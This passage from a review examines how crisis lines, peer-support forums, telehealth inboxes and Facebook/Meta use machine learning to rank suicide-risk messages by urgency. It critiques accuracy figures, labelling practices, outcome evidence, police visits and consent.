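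*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether urgency differs from distress. The study used 3,309 chats involving suicide risk from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. Volunteers and supervisors had judged the risk to be imminent, meaning within hours or days, in only 312 of them. Talk of a specific plan with intent most strongly predicted imminent risk, while talk of depression, emotional pain or being a burden to others predicted that the risk was not imminent. A system that ranked these people by how distressed they seemed could therefore put some of the most urgent cases further back in the queue.

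The model was weak. Given a random imminent chat and a random non-imminent one, it would score the imminent chat higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It found only about half of the imminent chats. The labels also partly reflected the service's procedure, because volunteers usually escalate a chat to a supervisor when someone discloses a specific plan. The model may therefore have learned what triggers an escalation as well as what precedes an attempt.

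### Reading the line's accuracy figures

Crisis Text Line tested its 2017 model on more than 45,000 new conversations and reports an accuracy of 90.2%. The model had 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the list of 50 words.

The post doesn't give the number of true emergencies among the 45,000 conversations, so the accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If the share was 3%, similar to the rate on 988 calls, there would have been 1,350 emergencies, and two very different detectors could reach the same accuracy.

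| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies found | 1,080 | 270 |
| Emergencies missed | 270 | 1,080 |
| False alarms | 4,140 | 3,330 |
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 7.5% |

A program that flagged nobody would reach 97%. The 13% reduction in the miss rate is also ambiguous without a starting point, since it could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 50% to 43.5%. The comparison does show that the trained model had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the word list, which changing the threshold alone usually can't achieve.

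The model in *Detecting Crisis* replaced the phrase scores with several neural networks. Crisis Text Line reports in a post that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and that the line could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The 86% is a sensitivity, so readers can't compare it with the earlier accuracy figure, and the post gives no false-alarm rate.

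The labels had also changed, and the networks now learned from conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", which looks more like a topic than a level of urgency. According to an article about the line in Interconnected, about a quarter of its conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and fewer than 1% require emergency services. The article doesn't make clear whether that is 1% of all conversations or only of the suicidal ones. A model that learned only this tag could move that quarter to the front of the queue without ranking the people in it by urgency. The tag may still have worked reasonably well if people in immediate danger write about suicide more openly than others do.

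The service still uses AI triage. The Interconnected article describes it as sending the most urgent messages to the top of the queue, and Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has a section on triaging. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* again gives the 86% accuracy figure, now calling the algorithm "86% effective", although the data behind it had grown from 65 million messages to more than 200 million. It is unclear whether the figure came from a new test.

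Crisis Text Line's methods may soon matter outside its own service. In August 2026 it bought Aselo, a contact-centre platform built with child helplines (Crisis Text Line, 2026). It is also helping to write safety standards for AI products that young people use, and expects the standards to appear by early 2027 (Crisis Text Line, 2026).

### What counsellors' labels record

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) examined a detector's errors by hand in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*. Crisis Text Line's posts include no such review. The researchers used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis app that mainly serves Utah and is staffed by clinical social workers. After each conversation, the counsellor had rated the client's risk as low, moderate, high or serious enough for an emergency referral. Emergency referrals made up 1.95% of the conversations. The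 researchers merged the top three levels into one "higher risk" group, so their results can't show how well the model identifies emergencies.

They compared a neural network with a simpler model based on the frequency of words and word pairs. Both models took the whole conversation as input, including the counsellor's messages.

| | Neural network | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.0% | 39.5% |
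| Specificity | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Chance of scoring a random higher-risk case above a random lower-risk one | 90.4% | 88.2% |

The neural network found many more of the higher-risk clients, but the last row shows that the two models ranked clients almost equally well. Much of the gap in sensitivity may therefore come from the threshold used for each model, and the simpler model would probably have found more of these clients with a lower threshold.

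Four reviewers then read all 65 test conversations in which the neural network disagreed with the counsellor. In 32 of these, the counsellor had rated the risk higher than the model did. Of these apparent misses by the model, 75% contained some talk of suicide, and 62.5% ended with the client's initial concern resolved. The reviewers agreed with the model in 15 of the 32.

The model's alerts in the other 33 conversations had counted as false alarms, but 60.6% of these conversations included talk of suicide. Some counsellors may therefore have underrated the risk or recorded it wrongly while busy with other clients. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the reviewers thought so. They judged 39% of these clients to be at higher risk in the table, but only 40% to be at lower risk in the text.

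Broadbent and colleagues conclude that the model learned real signs of risk despite inconsistent labels. The review supports this only in part. The reviewers did not read conversations where the model and the counsellor agreed, so they could not find cases that both had got wrong. In 25 of the 65 conversations they read, the outcome was unknown because the client had stopped replying.

Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model's lower rating may have been partly appropriate when the client's concern was resolved. That is reasonable if the rating is meant to judge whether someone is safe at the end of a conversation. It would be a serious mistake when ordering a queue, because a person who arrives in danger and leaves safe is someone the line needed to reach quickly.

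SafeUT's counsellors rate the encounter as a whole, and Crisis Text Line's survey also comes after the conversation. A counsellor who has just calmed someone down may record less danger than there was at the start. To avoid this, services could ask counsellors for two ratings, one of how urgent the person's situation was on arrival and one of how safe the person was at the end. The model that orders the queue could then be trained on the first rating.

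### The case against predicting suicide

Some researchers doubt that anyone can predict suicide well enough to act on the result. In *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, Franklin and colleagues (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. Known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that time. The low predictive values that Spittal and colleagues found suggest machine learning has not solved the problem.

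In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It recommends that they instead assess what each person needs and how to keep that person safe.

Ordering a queue is easier than predicting a death. The studies in Franklin's review followed people for nearly ten years on average, while a crisis line needs to know who should get an answer in the next few minutes. The software only has to put people in a better order than their time of arrival would, without estimating anyone's chance of dying. A counsellor then speaks to each person and can correct a mistake. NICE's concern about denying treatment applies less when everyone in the queue is due to get the same help.

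A short time frame does not remove the difficulty entirely. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued in 2006 that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", because suicide risk can change from minute to minute. If Simon is right, a score based on someone's first three messages may be out of date by the time a counsellor reads them. That is a reason to update the ranking when a waiting person writes again, and to avoid calling the police based on the score alone.

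The evidence that the queue works also covers only waiting times and agreement with counsellors. Neither of the line's posts on its models includes a measure of whether the people moved forward were less likely to come to harm. The argument that a ranking error delays help by only a few minutes holds only if people stay in the queue. On a busy night, someone the software wrongly ranks low may give up before reaching a counsellor.

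## ReachOut: ranking forum posts for moderators with limited time

ReachOut is an Australian online mental health service for young people. On its forum, people aged 14 to 25 write anonymously and support one another, while staff and trained young volunteers moderate. The moderators sometimes remove text that could upset readers or reveal who wrote it, but much of their work is replying, so they need to know which posts to answer first. Researchers at the University of Sydney built a public dataset for this problem and later used the live forum to test a detector trained on that dataset.

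### Labels that state how soon to reply

Milne, Pink and colleagues (2016), in *CLPsych 2016 Shared Task*, sorted 1,227 posts into four levels, using a decision tree with twelve possible reasons.

| Label | When a moderator should respond | Reasons for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Before any other post | The author, or someone they know, might hurt themselves or others |
| Red | As soon as possible | Acute distress, an earlier problem that has got worse, anger at ReachOut or another member |
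| Amber | At some point | Mild distress, past trauma, an earlier problem that has not got worse |
| Green | No need, as other members can reply | Support for another member, thanks and goodbye |

The levels reflect how soon a post needs a reply, so they don't match the categories of a content policy. A post showing acute distress and a complaint about ReachOut both need a quick reply, so they get the same label. A description of past trauma can wait, even if it is upsetting to read. The crisis label also covers posts about a friend in danger, which the *CRADLE Bench* labels exclude.

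The written definition of the top level requires imminent risk, but the question in the decision tree is only whether someone "might" get hurt. A person who might act next month could therefore receive the same label as someone who might act tonight.

Three of the researchers labelled the posts, guided by informal criteria from ReachOut, and read each one in its thread. They agreed on labels for the first 200 or so together, then worked separately. Their agreement on the rest, corrected for chance, was 0.71 after they set aside 22 posts that at least one of them found ambiguous. This shows that people can apply the levels fairly consistently, but not that moderators or clinicians would have chosen the same ones.

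### Forty crisis posts to learn from

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, used the posts for a competition in 2016 and ran it again with more data in 2017. *Using contextual information for automatic triage of posts in a peer-support forum* (Altszyler, Berenstein and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures for the 2017 competition.

| | Crisis | Red | Amber | Green | Total |
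|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 training | 39 | 110 | 249 | 549 | 947 |
| 2016 test | 1 | 27 | 47 | 166 | 241 |
| 2017 training | 40 | 137 | 296 | 715 | 1,188 |
| 2017 test | 42 | 48 | 94 | 216 | 400 |

(The 2016 paper gives its test set as 280 posts, but its label counts add up to 241.)

The organisers averaged the F1 scores for crisis, red and amber posts. This gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, and correctly labelling green posts does not directly raise the score. In 2016 three of the 15 teams tied for first place with 0.42, while a simple baseline scored 0.31.

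No system found the single crisis post, so every team scored zero on a third of the total. A system that found it while raising four false crisis alarms would have had an F1 of 0.33 for crisis posts, which would have added 0.11 to its average. The gap between the baseline and the winners was also 0.11, so one post could have reordered the teams.

The 2017 test set had enough crisis posts to give a meaningful score, but the teams still had only 40 to train on. The best average F1 was 0.467, and the best F1 for crisis posts alone was 0.484. A system with that crisis score might find about half of the crisis posts and be right in about half of its crisis alarms. Fewer alarms would be correct if crisis posts were rarer than in the test set, where they made up 10.5% of posts. If they made up 1% of a live stream, only about 8% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

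Teams did much better at deciding whether a post needed a moderator. One of Altszyler and colleagues' 22 models had the best F1 for separating green posts from the rest, 0.905, but scored only 0.328 on crisis posts. Their best model for crisis posts used the post's own words and a few details such as which board it appeared on. Across the 22 models, adding context such as the author's earlier posts and neighbouring posts in the thread tended to help with flagging posts but not with finding the most urgent ones.

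Choosing the model that best flagged posts would therefore have meant choosing a poor one for crises. This is good evidence for testing urgency separately, but weaker evidence that urgency needs a different kind of model. Altszyler and colleagues suggest that models with many features learned the habits of particular forum users, most of whom did not appear in the test set. With several thousand crisis posts to train on, context might have helped models detect crises too.

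More detailed labels also seem to help. One of the joint winners in 2016 trained its classifiers on the twelve reasons instead of the four levels. According to Milne and colleagues, this made the classifiers substantially better at telling red posts from amber ones.

### The detector on the live forum

*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) studied what happened when ReachOut started using such a detector in August 2016. The software labelled each new post and put unanswered crisis, red and amber posts on a to-do list beside the forum. The researchers compared the four years before launch with 114 days when moderators had the list but no training, and with 323 days after a training session. They also ran the software on the old posts so that the same detector labelled posts from all three periods.

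| Label | Median wait before launch | Median wait after launch | Median wait after training | Share answered, before launch and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 143 minutes | 47 minutes | 29 minutes | 80.6%, 81.6% |
| Red | 130 minutes | 42 minutes | 26 minutes | 75.8%, 80.1% |
| Amber | 129 minutes | 33 minutes | 30 minutes | 65.2%, 60.2% |
| Green | 38 minutes | 22 minutes | 33 minutes | 33.6%, 44.1% |

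Moderators already answered most crisis posts before they had the software, but they took hours. Afterwards, the typical response time for these posts fell by 80%, to 29 minutes.

Crisis posts still typically waited about as long as amber ones, though, so the software seems to have worked more as a flag than as a ranking for most posts. Waits followed the order of the levels mainly among the slower replies. After training, the middle half of waits spanned 76 minutes for crisis posts and almost five hours for amber posts.

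The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the software. A wave of new volunteers joined around the time of the training, and the number of active moderators was the best predictor of reply times. However, the largest falls in reply times came before the new volunteers joined. The paper is inconsistent about crisis posts. According to the abstract, the software made no significant contribution to faster crisis replies once forum activity was taken into account, but according to the results section, the trial period did.

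Nobody measured how many crises the detector missed on the live forum. If it labelled a crisis post green, that post's wait counted in the green row, so the waits in the crisis row could get shorter while people in crisis went unnoticed. The waiting times also cover only posts that a moderator answered. After training, 59 of the 320 posts that the software labelled as crises got no reply from a moderator, although some may have been false alarms or been answered by trainees or other members.

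The accuracy test can't fill this gap. Milne and colleagues' detector scored 0.65 on the 2016 test posts, far above the winners' 0.42, almost certainly because it found the one crisis post. If it had missed that post, it would have needed near-perfect results on red and amber posts to score 0.65, but its F1 for urgent posts (crisis and red together) was only 0.60.

Milne and colleagues worried that moderators would rely on the list and stop looking for danger elsewhere. They tuned the detector to favour sensitivity over predictive value, and gave ordinary members a way to add posts to the list. Moderators answered a larger share of green posts after training than before launch, which suggests that they had not stopped reading the rest of the forum. ReachOut could have estimated directly how many crises the detector missed by asking moderators to label a random sample of green posts, but the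 sample would have needed to be large because missed crises are rare.

### Measuring what a reader finds in the time available

The four labels don't rank posts within a level or reflect how long each case takes to read. *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment* (Shing, Resnik and Oard, 2020) instead starts with a clinician who has limited hours to assess a list of people from their Reddit posts. A ranking is good if it helps her find many people at severe risk before her time runs out.

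Their measure builds on time-biased gain, which Smucker and Clarke devised in 2012 for search engines:

TBG = Σ *g*ₖ × *D*(*T*(*k*)), where *D*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The sum runs over every position *k* in the list. The gain *g*ₖ is zero if the person at that position is not at risk. *T*(*k*) is the time the clinician spends on everyone ranked higher. The half-life *h* is the time by which half of clinicians would have stopped reading. An at-risk person therefore counts in full at the top of the list, half as much after *h* hours of reading and a quarter as much after 2*h*.

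For example, suppose a detector flags four people. Ana and Ben are at risk, while Cal and Dee are not. Each takes 30 minutes to assess, the half-life is 60 minutes, and finding someone at risk is worth 1.

| Order | Reading time before Ana and Ben | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee | 0 and 30 minutes | 1.00 + 0.71 = 1.71 |
| Cal, Dee, Ana, Ben | 60 and 90 minutes | 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the second order has half the gain because the clinician spends her first hour on people who are not at risk.

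Shing and colleagues' full measure counts each at-risk person as less than 1, because a clinician may skip the person's file or fail to recognise the risk in it. They set the chance of opening an at-risk person's file at 64% and the chance of then recognising the risk at 77%, so each person counts as 0.49 (0.64 × 0.77).

They also extended the measure to cover the order of each person's posts. One person in their data had written 1,326 posts, of which experts singled out two as evidence of risk. In this hierarchical form, the expected number of seconds needed to assess a person is

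*E* = 0.018 × Σ *W*ₗ × (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…(1 − *R*ₗ₋₁) + 7.8

*W*ₗ is the number of words in the person's *l*-th post, and *R*ₗ is the chance that this post settles the question so that the clinician can stop. The product in brackets is the chance that she reads as far as post *l*. Putting the most telling posts first shortens the assessment, so she reaches everyone further down the list sooner. Shing and colleagues prove that the assessment is quickest when posts are sorted by *R*/*W*, the chance of settling the question per word, with the highest first.

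To produce both rankings, they trained a neural network that learns how much weight to give each word, sentence and post when estimating a person's risk. It needs risk labels only for people, not for individual posts, and the posts are ranked by the weights it gives them. The researchers tested it on 242 Reddit users whom suicide risk specialists had rated, including 42 at severe risk. The table shows the hierarchical gain for two half-lives.

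| Order of people | Order of each person's posts | 1-hour half-life | 3-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Oldest first | 7.51 | 10.05 |
| Logistic regression | Newest first | 8.75 | 11.70 |
| Neural network | Newest first | 9.73 | 12.17 |
| Neural network | Chosen by the network | 10.39 | 12.49 |
| Best possible | Best possible | 19.78 | 20.39 |

With a three-hour half-life, a clinician using the network finds less than one more person than a clinician using logistic regression, a much simpler model, and reading the newest posts first. Reading the newest posts before the oldest improves logistic regression by twice the network's advantage. That advantage doubles when the half-life is one hour, which fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that reordering helps most when readers are short of time.

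These figures probably understate how much order matters, because they assume a reading speed of 0.018 seconds a word, or about 3,300 words a minute, which is far too fast for careful reading. Shing and colleagues took that speed from a study of people searching for documents and planned to replace it with their own measurements.

A more serious problem for a service that handles emergencies is that the formula ignores how soon each person needs help and how long they had already waited when the clinician started reading. It reduces the value of finding someone over time because the clinician may stop reading, and it uses the same rate for everyone. Among people at risk, the best-scoring order therefore puts those who are quickest to assess first. If Ana took 10 minutes to assess and Ben took 50, putting Ana first would give a gain of 1.89 and putting Ben first would give 1.56, even if Ben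 had a plan for tonight and Ana did not. A service could correct this by giving each person a separate half-life that starts when their message arrives. This would require labels that record how soon each person needed help.

### Comparing messages two at a time

Another way to rank messages is to have a language model compare every pair and pick the more urgent one. Gatto and colleagues argue that this avoids the need to agree on a definition of "urgent", which varies between clinicians and organisations. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs. The model judges each pair twice, once in each order, because language models can favour whichever message comes first. The messages picked most often go to the top.

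On real messages to an American hospital, the best trained model chose correctly in 77% of pairs, compared with 68% for the same model before training. The trained model was right 92% of the time when the two messages were at least four levels apart on the six-level urgency scale, but only 72% of the time when they were about one level apart.

For a message queue, the most relevant comparison is between judging messages in pairs and assigning each one an urgency level. Gatto and colleagues scored the sorted inboxes with a measure that rewards urgent messages near the top and penalises them near the bottom. On the hospital inbox, the trained model scored 0.75 when it compared pairs and 0.66 when it assigned levels. On an inbox of Reddit posts, it scored 0.61 and 0.62 respectively, so comparing pairs gave no advantage. Each inbox held only about 30 messages, so a few misplaced ones could change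 these results.

The test was also easier than a real queue. The researchers kept only pairs for which further checks by a language model found that the clinicians' replies made clear which patient was more urgent. They also removed messages whose replies recommended non-urgent mental health care, so the results provide little evidence about telling a crisis from ordinary distress. A message that loses most of its comparisons could also stay at the bottom of the queue indefinitely as new ones arrive. Gatto and colleagues suggest taking into account how long a message has already been in the inbox, which neither the ReachOut labels nor time-biased gain includes.

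Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, using 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed every message and found a hazard, such as a mental health, obstetric or heart problem, in 165 (8.2%). The researchers then asked general language models to identify the hazards and to escalate if in doubt. They also tested the same models on 41 cases written by physicians.

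| Model | Sensitivity, written cases | Sensitivity, real messages | Specificity, real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% |

The real messages used simpler language and far more slang than the invented cases. The results show that a high score on invented cases can fail to reveal most of the misses in a real inbox. They don't measure how well the models would compare two messages, because the models gave only a yes or no for each message.

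Basu and colleagues also looked for a setting that would catch at least 85% of hazards if clinicians checked every flagged message. Their best option, a word-frequency model, caught 85.5% and missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000. Picking 729 of every 1,000 messages at random would catch about 73% of hazards, so the model saved clinicians little reading.

Showing GPT-5.5 and Claude similar messages with known answers raised their sensitivity to 100% on the written cases but lowered it to 26.1% and 21.8% on the real messages. A developer who used sensitivity on the written cases to decide whether to run the models with or without these examples would have chosen the version that missed more patients in danger.

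## Facebook: suicide alerts inside a content moderation system

ReachOut's moderators spend much of their time replying to people, whereas Facebook's reviewers mainly decide whether posts break the company's rules. For years these reviewers also handled reports from users who feared a friend was suicidal. In 2017 Facebook added software that scanned posts, comments and live videos for suicidal expression and sent likely cases to the same review organisation, even if nobody had reported them.

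In March 2017, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced a limited test in the United States. By November, Facebook was expanding the system to other countries outside the European Union, according to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017).

### Where Facebook treated the two tasks differently

Moderators can protect viewers from a disturbing live video by cutting it off, but this also separates the broadcaster from people who might help. Facebook decided to keep a broadcast running when someone reported that the broadcaster might self-harm, so that friends who were watching could step in. As BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Using Artificial Intelligence To Help Prevent Suicide* points out, the company risked broadcasting a suicide.

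Written posts raise the same conflict, because hiding a post protects young readers but doesn't help its author. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets people write about their own struggles with suicide but hides those posts from teenagers, according to its *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026).

Facebook executives told Axios that humans reviewed every piece of content that triggered the company's suicide prevention system (*Facebook grapples with balance of humans and technology for safety*, 2018). But they conceded that automated review was the only way to keep up in other areas.

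Sorting posts by urgency can also produce a different order of review than sorting them by harm. Meta's guide to content review lists viral posts among those its reviewers now focus on, but a suicidal post that only three people have seen may need a faster response.

### Learning from near misses

Facebook (2018) explains that its team began with words and phrases that experts associated with suicide. These rules worked poorly because people use the same words in jokes and exaggerations. Crisis Text Line's list of 50 words had also worked poorly. Facebook then trained a classifier on examples. Card (2018) reports in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the early model still raised too many false alarms to be a useful filter for the reviewers.

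The team had relatively few suicidal posts to train on and a vast supply of ordinary ones. Card says the "big breakthrough" was using a smaller set of negative examples that users had reported as possibly suicidal but trained reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk. Many of these posts used the language of suicide to complain about homework.

An invented pair of posts shows why such near misses are useful:

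- "I can't do this any more. Goodbye, everyone."
- "I can't do this any more. Goodbye, chemistry homework."

Suppose the opening sentence appears in 10% of posts by people at risk and in 0.1% of random posts. The sentence is then 100 times as common among people at risk, so a classifier trained on those two groups gives both posts a high score. Now suppose the sentence also appears in 10% of near misses. A classifier trained to separate at-risk posts from near misses gives the sentence no weight and has to use the words after "Goodbye". Adding a million more posts about holidays and football would not have this effect, because hardly any contain the opening sentence.

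But a classifier trained only on near misses might learn that "everyone" signals danger and then flag "Happy birthday, everyone", because its training data contained no birthday greetings. Developers can avoid this by also including some ordinary posts. Card gives no error rates from before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The training examples came from user reports that Facebook already reviewed. According to *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues, 2018), reports that reviewers confirmed became positive examples, and reports they rejected became negative ones. Dan Muriello, who co-wrote the paper, was an engineer on the team that built the tools. Using these reports took little extra work and produced realistic examples, but the software learned mainly from posts that had alarmed somebody. Facebook acknowledges that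 many suicidal posts go unreported. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a report, the software learned to treat similar posts as safe.

These labels also didn't distinguish urgent posts from others. Reviewers used Facebook's content rules, the Community Standards, to decide whether a post expressed suicidal thoughts, so a post could count as a positive example whether or not the danger was immediate. To learn to judge urgency, a detector needs another kind of near miss: posts by people who are suicidal but not in immediate danger.

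### What friends' comments add

Facebook came closest to that comparison when it used the comments under posts. Its engineers noticed that friends wrote comments like "Tell me where you are" when the situation was most dangerous, while "Call anytime" was more typical under less urgent posts. They trained a separate classifier on individual comments from posts that reviewers had escalated to a second review for possible in-person help. This gave the system a label related to urgency, but the label came from reviewers' decisions, not from what happened to the person.

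The first version of the detector had two text classifiers, one for posts and one for comments. Each split text into short runs of words and gave more weight to those that appeared more often in suicidal examples than in others. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined the two scores with details such as the type of post. Facebook later added neural networks, including the one trained on comments from escalated posts.

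A post can have many comments, so the engineers combined the comments' scores by taking the highest score, the average and three percentiles. An average alone would hide a single worrying comment, such as a friend asking where the person who posted is. If one comment out of 20 scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14.

The random forest also used the day and time of the post. Card explains that, according to experts, the early hours of the morning and Sundays can be common times for contemplating suicide. In Facebook's best classifier, text accounted for 80% of the total feature importance, and circumstances such as the number of reactions accounted for the rest.

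Comments can signal urgency only after someone has read the post and replied. A person who has few friends online, or who posts while those friends are asleep, may get no comments until it is too late. The software could still flag the post from its text, but it would lack the evidence that best separated urgent cases from others.

Performance may also have varied by language, but Facebook's account has no error rates for individual languages. Facebook used associations between words of similar meaning to extend what its classifiers learned in one language to others, including some with little or no training data. Jokes and exaggerations don't always translate, so the near-miss examples that helped the classifiers in English may have helped less in other languages.

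### From a flag to a knock on the door

Reports from users and flags from the software went through the same process. Software ordered the waiting cases, which Gomes de Andrade and colleagues call queue prioritization. The review organisation included specialists trained in suicide and self-harm. Reviewers could jump to the moments in a video when comments, reactions and reports increased.

If a reviewer thought the author might be at risk, Facebook showed the author helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. These resources appeared the next time the author opened Facebook, which could be too late in an emergency. If danger seemed imminent, staff could contact local emergency services, and software helped them find the right service and estimate the author's location.

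Rosen reports that cases the software marked for immediate attention reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports, but he gives no times, so the difference could be minutes or hours. The marked cases were also the most concerning, and reviewers might have escalated them faster anyway. A fair test would compare similar cases with and without the mark, as the Copenhagen trial did by hiding half of its alerts.

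The company has published several counts of contacts with emergency services.

| Period | Published count | Cases included |
|---|---|---|
| One month in autumn 2017 | Over 100 | Found by the software |
| 2017 to September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Found by the software |
| About a year to November 2018 | 3,500 | Found by the software, outside Europe |
| 2025 | Over 19,000 | Facebook and Instagram posts worldwide |

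The 3,500 figure comes from MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), and the 2025 figure comes from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The 2025 figure works out at about 52 referrals a day, compared with about ten in 2018. But it includes Instagram and isn't limited to cases that the software found, so the increase doesn't show that the software found five times as many people.

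These counts don't measure how many people were in danger. Facebook would not tell MPR News how accurate the software was or how many of the 3,500 checks turned out to be emergencies. If 350 were emergencies, responders made nine unnecessary visits for each emergency they reached. By Elkan's rule, the checks were worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than nine times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. If only 35 were emergencies, missing one would have to be more than 99 times as bad, and the case for the programme is much weaker.

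The published figures also leave out what happened during the visits and how many suicidal users the system missed. The scoping review *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* concludes that researchers still need large, well-designed studies to determine whether such algorithms reduce suicides.

### The dispute over police visits and consent

In the United States, Facebook's call usually goes to a local 911 centre, which may send the police. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, has repeatedly criticised the system. His *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists risks including violent confrontations with police, unnecessary involuntary confinement and increased suicide risk. Privacy International's *Technology companies and medical providers experiment with suicide prediction*, which summarises another article by Marks, adds that police may search people's homes without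 a warrant.

*AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) cites a news report of one such visit, in which a police officer made a woman undergo a mental health check after Facebook alerted the authorities, even though she repeatedly said she did not intend to harm herself. Her denial doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, since people in danger may also deny it. But a crisis line counsellor would normally have talked with her first and sent emergency services against her wishes only as a last resort. Facebook's reviewers had to judge from what she and others had posted.

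Visits like this could also make people less willing to write openly. A mental health advocate told The Ringer (2017) that sharing her feelings with Facebook friends mattered to her because confiding in people offline had sometimes gone badly. Marks told MPR News that fear of the police could end such conversations. The researcher Megan Moreno told Scientific American that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report again. Fewer reports would also weaken Facebook's detector, which is trained on friends' reports and comments.

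The lack of consent is a separate objection. In a paper covered by CBS News, the psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett argue that Facebook should meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts. Users may not know that the company analyses their posts for suicide risk, according to *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*. Halsband and Heinrichs write that Facebook has not published the exact criteria its reviewers use.

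Antigone Davis, then Facebook's head of global safety, replied that releasing too much detail could let people "play games with the system", and that the company worked closely with experts in suicide prevention. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep the detector's signals secret, but a poor reason to withhold outcomes, since knowing what share of visits found an emergency would not help anyone evade detection. Facebook also says that it never shares suicide predictions with advertisers, and that the comments it analyses are aggregated and de-identified. Neither assurance resolves the objection about consent, because the system is meant to identify a particular person and possibly send someone to their home.

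On medical standards, Muriello said the team was not trying to make a diagnosis, only to get information to the right people quickly. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey calls the argument for regulating the algorithm like medicine "misguided and alarmist". Delaying a useful system until it meets a clinical standard could lead to preventable deaths. But without outcome data, it is hard to tell whether Facebook's system is useful enough for delay to have that effect.

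Halsband and Heinrichs ask whether the duty to help others requires Facebook to run its system. A passer-by who sees someone about to jump from a bridge has to try to help. They also imagine a bridge maintenance company whose cameras happen to show people climbing over the railings, and suggest that most people would not expect it to build a rescue service. They conclude that Facebook has no duty to run its system, but that companies can play an important role if they follow rules based on beneficence and autonomy. The account of duty they use also requires that the action will probably prevent the harm, and Facebook's published counts can't establish that its system meets this condition.

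The system's absence from the European Union is probably due to data protection law, which strictly limits processing a person's health information without explicit consent. The 2017 and 2018 accounts do not explain the absence.

### Alerts to parents

In February 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. The alerts reached the EU in May and supervising parents worldwide in August. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta extended them to Facebook searches in October. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press notes that only parents enrolled in Instagram's supervision tools receive the Instagram alerts.

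Meta set the threshold at "a few searches" because too many unnecessary alerts would make the feature less useful, but it accepts that some will still be false alarms. The search terms include the word "suicide", so a teenager researching a school essay could trigger an alert. A teenager who plans to attempt suicide that night but searches only once would not trigger one. Repeated searches may indicate distress, but they are a rough measure of how soon someone needs help.

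For conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, the company built a dedicated detector. Since July 2026 it has alerted supervising parents in four countries when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, and it plans to make these alerts available worldwide by the end of the year. Staff review every flagged chat first and notify the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The low threshold makes sense if a mistaken alert causes only worry and an awkward conversation. For a teenager whose parent is the source of the danger, an alert could make things worse. (ChatGPT's alerts to families raise the same problem.)

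In July Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's chat with a chatbot suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Facebook's engineers had called friends' reports and comments their strongest signal. A private chat has no reports or comments from friends, so the new system will have to judge the risk from the conversation itself.

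## Support chats: a telehealth message queue and a ride-hailing complaint desk

Some emergencies reach companies through channels built for routine customer service. Cerebral, an American online mental health company, receives thousands of chat messages a day from patients, mostly about matters such as appointments and medication. Fewer than 1% come from someone in crisis, and the company's software now gets most of those to a specialist within minutes. At the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi in 2018, frontline agents handled every complaint and inquiry, including reports of dangerous drivers. The agents heard repeatedly that a passenger was in danger, but they had no authority to act.

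### A keyword list followed by a trained model

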